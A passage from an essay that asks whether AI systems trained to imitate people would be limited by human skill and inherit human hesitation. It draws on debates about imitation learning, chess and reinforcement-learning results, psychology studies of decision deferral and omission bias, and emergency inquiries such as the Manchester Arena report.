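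Byrnes accepted that this could work in principle if designers had such a family. He objected to the easier route of training an imitator and then attaching a separate learning method. For example, a program that learned Pac-Man from people who were kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind to them if it went on learning by reinforcement to raise its score. The attached method removes the limit on skill, but the system is no longer a pure imitator, so the argument that pure imitation is safe no longer applies to it.

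One commenter trained a network to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training runs were 50 choices long, but the network, with its weights frozen, reportedly kept learning sensibly up to the hundredth choice. This is some evidence that an imitator can keep learning beyond the length of its training examples, though the rule is a short formula and the task is tiny.

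Several research papers make bigger claims for transformers trained on the records of reinforcement-learning agents as they improve. Byrnes complains that these papers rarely separate learning what the teacher did from learning how the teacher learned. Someone who watches a friend take twenty tries to beat a video game boss, and then beats it in two, has learned about the boss, but not necessarily how to learn as the friend did. Byrnes proposes cutting off the teacher's record while the teacher is still improving and checking whether the imitator overtakes the teacher. A commenter offered one paper as a counterexample, then conceded that the relevant graph couldn't show the imitator doing this, because it had probably seen the teacher's later, better games.

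If Wyeth is right, the skill limit is much looser than it looks, because the assistant's limit is everything the chemist could come to know. Inherited deferral would not change, because an assistant that faithfully copied her six months would also write to her former supervisor whenever she would have, and wait for the answer.

### Notes in place of learning

Language models can already partly make up for not changing their weights by writing things down and reading them back. Byrnes argues against relying on this with another thought experiment. A developer removes every trace of linear algebra from a language model's training data, then gives the trained model linear algebra textbooks to read. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that the books don't answer, or develop the subject further. Nobody in the discussion knew of anyone who had tried the experiment.

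He thinks the difficulty is that the concepts depend on one another. A reader can't understand a sentence about eigenvectors without understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires knowing what a matrix is. A transformer processes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes. Within that pass, each layer can build only on earlier ones, so the number of layers limits how many ideas the model can build on one another. When it writes the next token, it starts again from the same weights. A human student with the same books would take weeks or months, but her brain would change as she read, so by the fifth week she would easily understand a sentence that baffled her in the first.

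The best reply in the discussion was that a model can get around the limit on its layers by writing. It can put into words whatever its last layer works out, and those words become input to its first layer on the next pass. A model could write itself an explanation of matrices suited to how it reads, use that to explain eigenvectors, and continue in this way. Byrnes answered that such notes are just another textbook, so if no textbook could explain eigenvectors within a single pass, one the model wrote for itself couldn't either.

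That goes too far if it means that notes never help, since a better explanation takes less work to understand. It is also unclear how many layers of new concepts a research project needs. The commenter suspected that automating AI research would need far fewer than inventing linear algebra from nothing, because the fields it draws on already have well-developed concepts. But the commenter also admitted that current models are bad at this kind of learning, and that training on text might not produce the ability, though reinforcement learning might do so inefficiently. That concession matters a lot for a pure imitator, which has had no reinforcement learning.

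*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) directly compares methods that change a model's weights with methods that change only the instructions or notes it reads, though on tasks far easier than developing a new science. The researchers put Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, through three unrelated tasks in order: using software tools, answering finance questions, and answering biology questions. Each task had 500 training examples.

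GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, raised accuracy on the finance task by almost 40% during the finance stage, but nearly all of that gain was gone after the biology stage. ACE, which keeps a running playbook of advice, was a little steadier but also declined after the biology stage. SDFT, which retrains the model while keeping it close to its previous version, was the only method in the comparison to finish with all three scores at or above where they started.

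The playbook did better where the tasks were alike. When the model carried out chains of actions inside an application, both ACE and ordinary fine-tuning beat the untrained model at every chain length, although success fell as the chains grew. Notes seem to help with similar tasks but work poorly when the subject changes. This result fits Byrnes's view but doesn't test the hard part of it. The model was small, and the researchers ran it without its step-by-step reasoning mode, which the commenter's reply relies on.

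### Many fast copies

Cohen proposes running many fast copies of a recorded group, none of which would need to be cleverer than the people in the group. A thousand copies running at ten times human speed would do 10,000 person-years of work in a year. In the discussion of his proposal, he preferred to let the copies organise themselves flexibly, with some managing others and assigning work, so that they could divide a large problem as a company would.

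This overcomes the skill limit when the only obstacle is the amount of labour. Many unsolved problems are probably like that, in that a competent person could solve them but nobody has the twenty years it would take. It doesn't help when that person would have to become a different sort of expert along the way. If the copies can't learn, then even over 10,000 person-years of work, each copy has only the skills it started with and the notes left by earlier copies.

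Whether more attempts help depends on why a single attempt fails. If each copy has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of finding the right conditions for the compound, the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is about 63%. If each fails because the chemist lacks a concept that the answer requires, all thousand attempts will fail. Copies of one person share that person's blind spots, which is a reason to record a varied group.

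Laboratory work also limits how much faster thinking can help. Suppose each round of her work takes two days of thinking and five days in the furnace. Infinitely fast thought would shorten the round from seven days to five. More furnaces would let her copies run rounds side by side, but wouldn't shorten a sequence in which each round depends on the last.

Copies remove one part of inherited deferral. When the chemist waits for her former supervisor, much of the delay comes from the supervisor being busy, and an imitation of the supervisor could answer in seconds. Copies don't shorten the wait for a measurement, or for permission from a person with the authority to give it. If she would shelve the flask until somebody understands the compound better, her copies would do the same, however many there are.

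Another participant in that discussion doubted that imitators would be ready in time to matter. An imitator has to model its demonstrator's quirks and mistakes as well as good ideas, while a system pursuing a goal can ignore whatever is irrelevant to that goal. The participant suggested that this is why reinforcement-learning agents reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitators did. Cohen replied that an imitator needs to model people only in the situations they will actually be in, whereas a planner also has to predict how they would react to actions it only considers taking. Neither of them had measurements of the resources needed to imitate a researcher faithfully, and how much usefulness is lost by relying on an imitator depends on what alternatives are available at the time.

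### Imitating people who have help

Designers could also repeatedly apply Christiano's suggestion of imitating a person who already has AI help. Suppose the chemist alone does one hour of work on a question, and an imitator learns to do the same. She then takes on harder questions with ten of these imitators to delegate to, so each answer contains 11 hours of work. A new imitator learns to produce those answers by itself. If she then delegates to ten of the new imitators, each answer contains 111 hours of work, and after another round it contains 1,111.

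Nobody unaided could put that much work into an hour, so the imitator exceeds unaided people in at least that way. Whether it can find things they could never have found depends on whether the problem can be divided into pieces that somebody can do in an hour. Byrnes's argument applies fully here, because an hour is generally too short for people to build new concepts. A hundred people who each get an hour with an unfamiliar textbook, and who can only pass each other notes, are in much the same position as his frozen transformer. Designers could let each person work for a month instead, but then the imitator has to reproduce a month of learning.

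Cohen raised the more practical worry that if the human always ends up as the manager, the training data will contain a lot of managing and very little of the work being managed, such as making a good spreadsheet for the manager. The designers would have to arrange for the human to do those jobs too, or the lower levels would not improve after the first round.

Christiano's scheme was meant to address the skill limit, and it reduces inherited deferral only if the chemist hesitates for lack of help. If she hesitates because she hasn't had time to check something, ten assistants can check it, and her imitator will learn from a more decisive person. But if she hesitates because she thinks nobody should act on a strange result without outside review, she will keep hesitating in every round, and so will each generation of assistants.

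### Chess players that beat the players they copied

Imitators can already outperform each of their demonstrators in some conditions, and researchers have worked out why. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on chess games from the website Lichess, which had about a billion available. The training data contained only the written moves and results, without ratings, and the models learned to predict what came next. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and a third on games by players up to 1500. The team then rated each model from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

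The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but only when the team lowered a setting called temperature, which controls how a model chooses its moves. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move with the probability it has learned. At 0.001, where the big gains came, it almost always picks the most likely move.

Suppose that in some position, players find the right move 40% of the time and make each of six different blunders 10% of the time. An imitator at temperature 1 also finds the right move 40% of the time. Near temperature 0 it almost always finds it, because no single blunder is as common, so the players in effect vote on the move. Zhang and colleagues proved that without a change such as lowering the temperature, the model can't beat its best demonstrator, assuming that every demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied the data for any given position.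 In the real games, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6% for the model capped at 1000. Most of the benefit came from a few positions in which an ordinary player might have made a losing mistake.

The model capped at 1500 didn't surpass its demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes alone don't explain the gap between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. Better players vary less in the moves they choose, and voting doesn't remove the mistakes they share. They add that their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't devise.

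Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separate this voting effect from two others in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a world of fictional people and places, gave simulated experts different pieces of knowledge about it, and trained the language model GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. When each of 100 experts knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. About 20 experts knew any given fact, and the other 80 gave many different wrong answers.

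If experts write more about what they know than about what they don't, a model can also learn to answer legal questions as lawyers do and medical questions as doctors do. It then outperforms any single expert across the full range of questions, even though each fact it knows was already known to at least one of them.

The remaining effect comes closest to discovery. Abreu and colleagues set questions that require two facts, where no single expert knows both. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that founder was born, nobody can say where the company's founder was born, but the answer follows from what they wrote. They argue that a model can learn to chain facts when doing so is simpler than memorising every combination. A good deal of real science might work like this, with a method in one field and the problem it would solve in another. But somebody must already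 know each piece. If none of the hundred experts knows the fact about the chemist's new compound, neither voting nor combining their knowledge can supply it.

All of this raises the skill limit from the best individual to something like the best use of what the whole group knows. But with the voting trick, a model at a temperature near 0 no longer chooses actions with human probabilities, so strictly it is no longer a human imitator. It would also magnify caution, like the robot that never leaves a pause. If chemists set a puzzling flask aside 60% of the time, the model would do so every time, because the setting that removes a chess player's blunders would also remove the less common choice to go ahead.

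### What learning from results adds

The 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, directly compares imitation with optimisation. The researchers trained one network to predict the moves in human games and another by self-play from random weights, and gave both players look-ahead search. The human-trained player was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of its training. Centuries of human play had left many good ways to play Go undiscovered, and a system trained on the results of its own games found some of them.

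A comparison closer to research is between a language model trained only to predict text and the same model after reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, developers can have a computer check the model's answers and reward the correct ones. This training clearly makes models more likely to solve a problem on the first try, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches them anything they couldn't already do.

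They measure this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose the original model solves one problem 2% of the time and another 0.5% of the time. Given 256 attempts at each, it has a 99% chance of solving the first and a 72% chance of solving the second. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 60% of the time and the second never. The average success rate has risen from about 1% to 30% on a single attempt but fallen from 86% to 50% over 256 attempts.

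Yue and colleagues (2025) reported this kind of pattern in real models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises their finding that the training often improved success on the first attempt, but that with many attempts the trained models solved no more problems than the originals, and sometimes fewer. This happens because a model can learn only from answers it produces. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 tries and training samples 16 answers, there is a 1.6% chance that at least one is right. Usually there is no correct answer to reward, so the problems that most need a new way of thinking provide the least training signal.

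By contrast, the ProRL project (2025) reported that reinforcement learning, continued for long enough, led to solutions that the original model didn't find however often it tried. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reviews both groups of results and favors the view that training produces new abilities. It argues that training improves the small steps a model can already do, so the model can combine them into long chains of reasoning that it never produced before.

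Both could be right. Suppose a problem takes 10 steps and the original model gets each step right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, the model succeeds 60% of the time, and a sceptic can fairly say that the ability was there all along. With 40 steps, the original model succeeds about once in a trillion attempts and the trained one 13% of the time. The original model could already do each step, but nobody would ever have seen it solve the whole problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* sensibly proposes checking whether the trained model can solve problems that the original couldn't, given the same large number of attempts. It also argues that training on problems in a suitable order can achieve this where the standard method doesn't.

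The answer makes only a limited difference to the objection to imitation, because either way the advantage comes from having a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones. If the sceptics are right, an imitator could match the trained model by making hundreds of attempts and keeping the one that passes the check. This would take a lot of computing but lose no discoveries. However, picking the highest-scoring of many attempts is search, so the combination would itself be an optimising system. If the sceptics are wrong, a pure imitator misses some solutions altogether.

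Games give fast, clear feedback, but much of science doesn't. A program can play millions of games of Go, each with a definite winner. If a chemist's furnace runs one experiment a day, a million experiments take about 2,700 years, and a failed one may mean bad conditions, a dirty flask or a compound that can't exist. Mathematics is somewhere in between. A commenter cited a recent success by a system of language models as a sign that such systems could learn from their own output, and Byrnes replied that the system had used Lean, a program that checks proofs. Human mathematicians managed without such a program for a very long time. Most questions in AI alignment research have no comparable check. The results from games show that people leave a lot undiscovered even in subjects they have studied for centuries, but not how much a machine would discover where feedback is slow and ambiguous. The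 record of AI systems on open research questions is better evidence of that.

None of these comparisons measures whether a model inherits the habit of deferring from the people it imitates, because none of the tasks allows or rewards deferral. A chess player has to move on their turn, and a model given a mathematics problem gets no credit for suggesting that someone more senior look at it. A chemist at work can postpone a decision or pass it to someone else, and an assistant that had learned from her would have the same options and her habit of using them.

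## Experiments and surveys: do people defer when a decision is unfamiliar?

The objection assumes that people faced with something new will usually wait or consult someone. The best-known experiments on deferral vary how evenly matched the options are, how much information is missing, or how important the choice is, but not how familiar the decision is. An unfamiliar decision often differs from a familiar one in all of these ways, so the experiments do test the assumption, but only indirectly.

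### Putting off a choice

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine passing a shop on the day of a one-day sale. One group of 121 could buy a popular Sony CD player for $99 or wait until they knew more about the models, and 34% chose to wait. Another group of 124 could also choose a top-of-the-range Aiwa player for $169, and 46% waited. Adding a second good option made people less likely to buy anything. When a third group saw the Sony next to an inferior Aiwa at full price, only 24% waited.

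Tversky and Shafir published the work in 1992 as *Choice under Conflict*. In *Reason-based choice*, Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) explain the effect by proposing that people look for a reason to justify their decision. A bargain is a good reason to buy, but two different bargains leave the buyer without a reason to prefer either. The effect also appeared with real rewards. Students who had earned $1.50 could exchange it for a metal pen worth a little over $2, and 75% did. When students could choose between that pen and a pair of plastic ones, only 47% gave up the money for either.

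Replications have cast doubt on whether these effects can be reproduced. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* reports 40 replications, some direct and some with altered designs, with 26,703 participants in total. It concludes that finding a robust link between conflict and deferral will take more research. The gap between 34% and 46% came from 245 students, so it is weak evidence compared with replications that had about a hundred times as many participants.

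Even if the original figures were right, they would support the objection only modestly. More than half of the students with two good options bought one of them. Choosing between two CD players is also an ordinary kind of hard choice, whereas the chemist with a strange compound may not even know what her options are.

Another of Tversky and Shafir's experiments is closer to the chemist's situation, because it concerns waiting for information. Students imagined that they had just taken a tough exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Of those told they had passed, 54% bought it, as did 57% of those told they had failed. But when the result was still two days away, only 32% bought it, and 61% preferred to pay $5 to keep the offer open until they knew. Many of them were apparently paying for news that wouldn't have changed their decision. The chemist might similarly delay a reaction to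 wait for a measurement, even though she would run it whatever the result.

People also put off decisions simply because they matter. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* describes seven experiments in which people deferred important decisions more often than unimportant ones, even when waiting cost money and brought no material benefit. They did not do this when one option was clearly better. The finding supports the objection in one way, because the tasks people most want advanced AI to do are important ones. But it also means that when people hesitate over a major new problem, researchers can't tell how much of the hesitation comes from its novelty. An AI that imitates them might hesitate just as much over an important decision that people had made many times before.

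Slight evidence suggests that familiarity itself makes people readier to choose. Dhar (1997) found that people were more likely to avoid choosing when the options were similarly attractive, and that this effect shrank if they had first practised making trade-offs. However, his work is among the research that the replications call into question. In a small study of 45 people, *Decide To Defer* (Su, 2023) found that participants deferred more early in the experiment than later, possibly because they had got used to the task, or because they were tired and wanted to finish.

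The strongest predictor of deferral in Su's study was the average value of the options. People mostly declined to choose when none of the options was very good. If that held in the laboratory, the chemist would be more likely to set aside an unpromising compound than a promising one, which is nearly the opposite of what would have to be true for the objection to work.

### When acting could do the harm

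People have a better reason to wait when acting might hurt someone. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) told 53 students about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the disease completely, but its side effects would kill some children. The students gave the highest risk of death from the vaccine at which the government should still make it compulsory. Anyone who wanted the fewest deaths should have accepted up to 9 in 10,000. But 57% chose a limit between 1 and 8, and another 23% would accept no risk at all.

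The students mainly objected to killing children who would otherwise have lived. When they learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, 47% accepted the highest risk, compared with 9% before. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to treat harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by failing to act. Some students also disliked compulsion, but that can't be the whole explanation, because in a second experiment people were about as reluctant to vaccinate their own child as to support a law requiring vaccination.

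That second experiment comes closest to testing unfamiliarity with the stakes held fixed. Ritov and Baron told participants that 100 in every 10,000 children were susceptible to death from the vaccine, and that no available test could show which ones. They kept the overall death rate the same, so this information should have made no difference, but twelve people became less willing to vaccinate and only two became more willing. The average death rate that participants would accept for their own child fell from about 5.5 to 4.4 in 10,000. It fell to 3.2 when the description made the missing fact more vivid by attributing the danger to a high level of a certain chemical in the child's body.

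An equivalent gap in what they knew about the disease had no such effect. In a third experiment with 30 students, being told that an unidentifiable group was at risk from the vaccine made 18 people less inclined to vaccinate and 3 more inclined. Being told the same about the disease made 8 less inclined and 10 more inclined. So missing information about the effects of acting discouraged people from acting, but missing information about the effects of doing nothing didn't encourage them to act.

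If the same is true in a laboratory, it is the best psychological support for the objection. A chemist working with a new compound can easily list what nobody knows about how it will react. Nobody knows what the laboratory would lose by not running the experiment either, but people are less likely to dwell on that. The chemist could therefore hold back more as a task became less familiar, even if the actual danger stayed the same.

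There is still little evidence for this. The participants were a few dozen students making imaginary decisions about children's deaths, and most new research puts nobody's life at risk. Ritov and Baron write that most participants in their studies show no bias, which is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, where four in five set a limit below 9. They also mention earlier work in which people in positions of responsibility showed the opposite bias, towards acting.

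A later review, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), pooled 21 samples from 13 articles and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. At that size, the average person judging a harmful action would condemn it more strongly than about 67% of people judging an equally harmful omission. Some of the review's checks suggested that studies finding an effect were more likely to be published, so the true effect may be smaller. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb question whether what the vaccination studies measured is really an omission, or really a bias.

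The pooled effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions, so people seem to condemn harmful actions more readily than they avoid them. The choice of training material could therefore affect how cautious an imitator is. A log of the chemist's actions records how often she went ahead, while essays, reviews and accident reports also record how harshly people judged those who went ahead and were wrong. An assistant that learned its habits from such writing might be more cautious than the people who wrote it.

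### Commanders who keep deliberating

An emergency commander who waits may lose lives, whereas a student answering a questionnaire loses nothing. Laurence Alison, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, and several colleagues have studied why experienced commanders sometimes fail to act anyway, a problem they call decision inertia. *Decision Inertia in Critical Incidents* (Power and Alison, 2019) describes commanders who want to act but repeatedly assess the situation, think of options and evaluate them until the opportunity has passed. This is most likely when every option looks bad. Unlike the shopper who walks away from two CD players, these commanders are working hard on the decision.

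*Decision inertia* (Alison, Power and colleagues, 2015) describes the largest study of this kind, a two-day training exercise for 194 experienced responders from 14 agencies, including the police, fire and ambulance services. In the exercise, two aeroplanes collided over a city. One fell on a residential tower and the other on a power station. The agencies sat in separate rooms and sent messages through a central control room, labelling each as a request for information, a decision or an action. On average, an agency sent about 56 requests for information, 30 decisions and 16 actions.

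Those numbers are weak evidence of hesitation. Alison and colleagues acknowledge that requests for information will always outnumber decisions, and that participants may have thought the message system was mainly for asking questions. The exercise also didn't include a routine incident for comparison, so we can't tell whether the responders asked more questions because the crash was unusual.

Five outside experts picked out six issues in the exercise on which the agencies needed to work together. On two of them, coordinating resources and sorting casualties, the agencies mostly sent messages about their own affairs and asked for information. Neither issue had a deadline or a clear goal from the senior commanders, and both involved more than two agencies. The agencies did better where the commanders had set a goal. For example, the commanders told the local authority to organise a centre for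 people affected by the crash, and most messages on that issue passed between agencies and were about getting things done.

All six issues came from the same extraordinary crash, so its strangeness can't explain why the responders handled some issues better than others. Deadlines, numbers and leadership might explain the difference, but six issues are too few to establish that, and the correlation between the number of these obstacles and the number of messages between agencies was not statistically significant (r = −0.54, p = 0.27). Alison and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

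Fear of blame may also slow commanders down. *How Uncertainty and Accountability can Derail Strategic ‘Save Life’ Decisions* (van den Heuvel, Alison and Crego, 2012) linked accountability to stalled decisions in counter-terrorism simulations. An AI trained to imitate commanders who feared an inquiry would copy their hesitation. This would be especially pointless, because the AI would not face the career risk that made hesitating sensible for a person.

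Power and Alison (2017), in *Redundant Deliberation About Negative Consequences*, also interviewed 31 police, fire and ambulance commanders about what made their decisions difficult. Interviews like these can show what getting stuck is like but not how often it happens, because researchers who ask about difficulties will hear about them. In earlier studies of police incidents, officers carried out their strategic decisions in most cases, even when the problem was poorly defined.

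Novelty might slow experts down because they can't draw on experience of similar situations. Alison and colleagues review interviews with expert firefighters by the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that the firefighters rarely compare options. They recognise a situation as similar to one they have dealt with, consider the response that worked then, and use it if it seems good enough. If a fire were unlike any they had seen, they would have to reason more slowly, like beginners. But that could mean only a few extra minutes of thought, and it doesn't follow that they would hand the decision to someone else or never reach one.

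### Scientists who choose familiar problems

Scientists usually have more time than firefighters, and they can avoid an unfamiliar problem by working on a different one. To test how scientists treat other people's new ideas, Boudreau and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, but also to proposals close to their own expertise, so they did not mark down only unfamiliar work.

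Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015) used millions of biomedical abstracts to map which chemicals researchers had already studied together, then checked whether each new paper stayed within the known connections or added to them. Risky strategies were rare. Innovative papers were more likely to have a large impact, but the extra reward didn't make up for the greater risk of never getting published. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) found another deterrent, delayed recognition. They counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to become very heavily cited in the long run, but they did poorly on the short-term citation counts that funders and universities often use.

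A field may publish few novel papers because scientists avoid risky work or because most of their risky work fails. Suppose it publishes five risky papers a year. Perhaps only five groups tried anything risky and all of them succeeded, in which case scientists are avoiding novelty and bolder demonstrators would help. Or perhaps fifty groups tried and forty-five failed and published nothing, in which case scientists are running into the skill limit and bolder demonstrators wouldn't help. The published papers would look the same either way, but laboratory notebooks and rejected grant applications would show the difference.

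The work on rewards suggests that avoidance is at least part of the explanation. If novel work is harder to publish and takes longer to win recognition, a scientist with a contract to renew has good reason to choose something safer, whatever her abilities. Foster and colleagues also found that prizewinners' careers fit a pattern of occasionally gambling on extraordinary results, so some people evidently can do such work when they take the risk.

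Avoiding novelty is also different from deferring, because a scientist who picks a safe project still gets on with it. Her habits would matter a lot if a laboratory asked an AI that imitates her to choose its research programme or judge its grant applications, because the AI would favour familiar work. They would matter less if the laboratory had already chosen an unfamiliar compound and told the AI to make it. None of these studies followed scientists' daily work after they committed to a novel problem.

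### People who act when they should wait

In some jobs, people instead err by acting when they would do better to hold back. Bar-Eli and colleagues (2007) studied penalty kicks in top-level football and found that goalkeepers nearly always dived to one side, although they would have stopped more shots by staying in the centre. Their explanation is that everyone expects a goalkeeper to dive, so letting in a goal looks more foolish after standing still than after diving the wrong way.

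Penalties are very familiar to goalkeepers, so the study is weak evidence about how people handle novelty. But it does show that people don't have a general preference for doing nothing. The vaccination studies and the penalty study can both be right if people lean towards whichever choice would be easier to defend afterwards. A surgeon, a trader and a safety inspector might then respond differently to the same uncertainty, and their imitators would too. Deadlines also matter. Alison and colleagues cite research in which time pressure made people more willing to take risks and more likely to carry out a choice.

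Individuals also differ on the same task. In Su's study, 28 of the 45 participants deferred on fewer than about a fifth of their choices, and the other 17 deferred more often. The premise that people tend to wait on novel tasks is therefore too broad. Missing information about the effects of acting seems to make some people hold back, and important decisions make them hold back too, but the size of the effect depends on who is deciding and what others expect of them.

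### Which people the imitator copies

These differences give designers a good deal of control over how often an imitator waits. Suppose 100 chemists each receive an unfamiliar compound, and 80 set it aside while 20 run the reaction. An imitator that samples from the group's behaviour runs the reaction one time in five, while one that always takes the most common response never runs it. If the designers train only on the 20 who went ahead, the imitator will usually run it, but not always, because someone who was bold with one compound may be careful with the next.

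The first imitator's behaviour over a whole project depends on whether its later choices are consistent with its earlier ones. Suppose the project has five points at which a chemist might stop, and the same 20 of the 100 chemists go ahead at every one. One in five of the real chemists would finish. An imitator that drew a fresh response at each point would finish with probability 0.2⁵, or once in 3,125 attempts. Fresh draws can also make an imitator go ahead too often. If the only decision was whether to start, and it drew again every morning, it would have started within ten days 89% of the time, while 80 of the real chemists would still not have started. A well-trained imitator avoids both errors because it takes its own earlier actions into account. If it went ahead at the first point, it predicts what a person who had also gone ahead there would do at the second.

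If the demonstrator is a group, as in Cohen's proposal to record people in a house, the group's decision rules matter as much as its members. If ten people each independently favour going ahead with probability 0.2, and going ahead needs a majority of at least six, it happens about 0.6% of the time. That rises to 89% if any one of them may go ahead alone. The designers could therefore turn a very hesitant imitator into a very active one by changing only the group's decision rule.

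Choosing bold demonstrators weakens the safety case, though, because an imitator is attractive mainly for doing only what its demonstrators would do. Suppose that 15 of the 20 chemists who went ahead had good reasons to think the reaction was safe, and the other 5 ignored a warning sign. Reckless people make up 5% of the original group but 25% of the chosen one, so an imitator that samples from the chosen group is five times as likely to behave recklessly as one that samples from all 100. It also loses the records of the 80 who stopped, which include most of its examples of chemists recognising a reaction they shouldn't run.

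If designers keep one demonstrator in five, by whatever rule, the damage is limited because no action can become more than five times as likely as it was in the full group. An action that none of the 100 would ever take still has probability zero. This assumes that the imitator copies the chosen people accurately and acts as one of them throughout the project. On that assumption, picking bolder people departs much less from imitation than training a system to maximise the number of new compounds, because that training sets no such limit.

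The limit loosens each time the designers select again. If they keep the best-performing fifth of the bold chemists, the factor rises to 25. After ten rounds it would be nearly ten million, though that many rounds would be practical only with large numbers of imitators in place of people. By then the designers would in effect be searching for whatever behaviour scored best, and having started from human behaviour would offer little reassurance.

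Choosing people for their judgement would be safer than choosing them for their boldness. The designers would keep those who stopped at the warning sign and went ahead when there wasn't one. To identify which pauses were worthwhile, they would need records of how the decisions turned out as well as what people did.

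## Case reports: what waiting and acting did in emergencies without precedent

After a disaster, official inquiries establish what people knew, when they acted or held back, and what followed, often to the minute.

### Fire engines three miles away

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the City Room, a foyer of the Manchester Arena, as a concert was ending. The first police officer entered the room about a minute later, and armed officers soon established that there were no gunmen inside. The first fire engine took just over two hours. The chronology in the report of the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022) includes these times:

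| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:31 | The bomb explodes |
| 22:34 | Police notify the fire service's control room |
| 22:40 | The control room reaches the duty liaison officer, who sends crews to Philips Park fire station |
| 22:54 | The first engine arrives at Philips Park |
| 23:39 | Rescuers carry the last living casualty out of the City Room |
| 23:40 | The liaison officer arrives at Philips Park |
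| 00:36 | The first engine arrives at the scene |

Philips Park is three miles from the Arena. According to The Independent's *Mobilising miles from scene ‘led to fire crews arriving two hours later’*, the liaison officer had rejected a police inspector's suggestion to meet at a car park near the Arena. According to a Fire Brigades Union summary, he was following the plan for a roaming gun attack because the police had reported an explosion and possibly gunfire. Two of the engines he sent to Philips Park came from a station nearer the Arena, which national procedures ruled out as a meeting point because it was too close. He also tried to phone the police duty officer but couldn't get through.

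That officer had declared Operation Plato, the police plan for a roaming gunman, at 22:47. The fire service didn't learn of this until 00:15. The BBC's *Manchester Arena Inquiry* reports that he testified he deliberately broke policy by not telling the fire and ambulance services, and that he did so to save lives.

The delay probably contributed to one death. John Atkinson was bleeding heavily from his legs, and a member of the public had tied a belt around one of them. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the inquiry, concluded that Atkinson would probably have lived if someone had stopped or greatly slowed the bleeding by 23:16. Rescuers began carrying him out on a makeshift stretcher at 23:17, and his heart stopped at 23:47. If firefighters had been in the room shortly after 22:45, they would have got him out much sooner. But Saunders also blamed the ambulance service, which sent too few paramedics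 into the room, and the companies responsible for first aid at the Arena. He found a remote possibility that a better rescue could have saved one other victim, and concluded that it could not have saved the remaining twenty.

This case supports the objection less than it first appears to. The liaison officer had a procedure, but it was for a different kind of attack, so he didn't stall for lack of one. The police commander in the City Room thought it safe enough for rescuers without special protection, but nobody from any of the emergency services asked him, so more consultation would have shortened the delay.

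Saunders also rejected the idea that the firefighters were afraid. Those who gave evidence were angry and ashamed at having missed the rescue. But some commanders were cautious about sending people into danger. An imitator of the firefighters would therefore have favored going in, while an imitator of the liaison officer would have sent everyone to Philips Park. It might have done the same with a crew of robots, because every commander in its training data would have had lives to protect.

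Faster software copies of the officers would have removed some of the delay. The liaison officer reached Philips Park an hour after he heard about the bomb, and software wouldn't have had to travel. Copies of the police duty officer could have answered every call at once. But faithful copies of him would also have kept quiet about Operation Plato, and copies of the liaison officer would have held the fire engines back until told it was safe to move.

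### Vaccines and the value of a month

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed a vaccine within days. The first person to receive a COVID-19 vaccine outside a trial got it on 8 December, which was extremely fast compared with earlier vaccines. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair’s Statement* gives part of the credit to the British government for being willing to fund development before anyone knew whether it would succeed, and part to the medicines regulator for its new approach to authorisation.

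Some people still thought one stage was needlessly slow. To find out whether a vaccine works, researchers normally give it to half of a large group and wait for people to catch the disease in daily life. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 participants, and its main result was based on 170 cases of illness, 162 of them in the unvaccinated half. In March 2020 the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed human challenge trials instead, in which researchers deliberately expose vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers to the virus and so need far fewer people. When British researchers later exposed 34 unvaccinated volunteers, 18 became infected. At that rate, about 300 unvaccinated volunteers would produce 162 infections, while Pfizer's trial needed more than 21,000 to produce 162 illnesses.

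Supporters argued that the risk to healthy young adults was small and that people may already accept comparable risks for others, for example by donating a kidney. Critics answered that doctors had no proven treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill, and that nobody knew the long-term effects of infection. Results from volunteers in their twenties might not apply to people in their eighties, who were most at risk. Researchers would still have needed to vaccinate thousands of people to look for rarer side effects.

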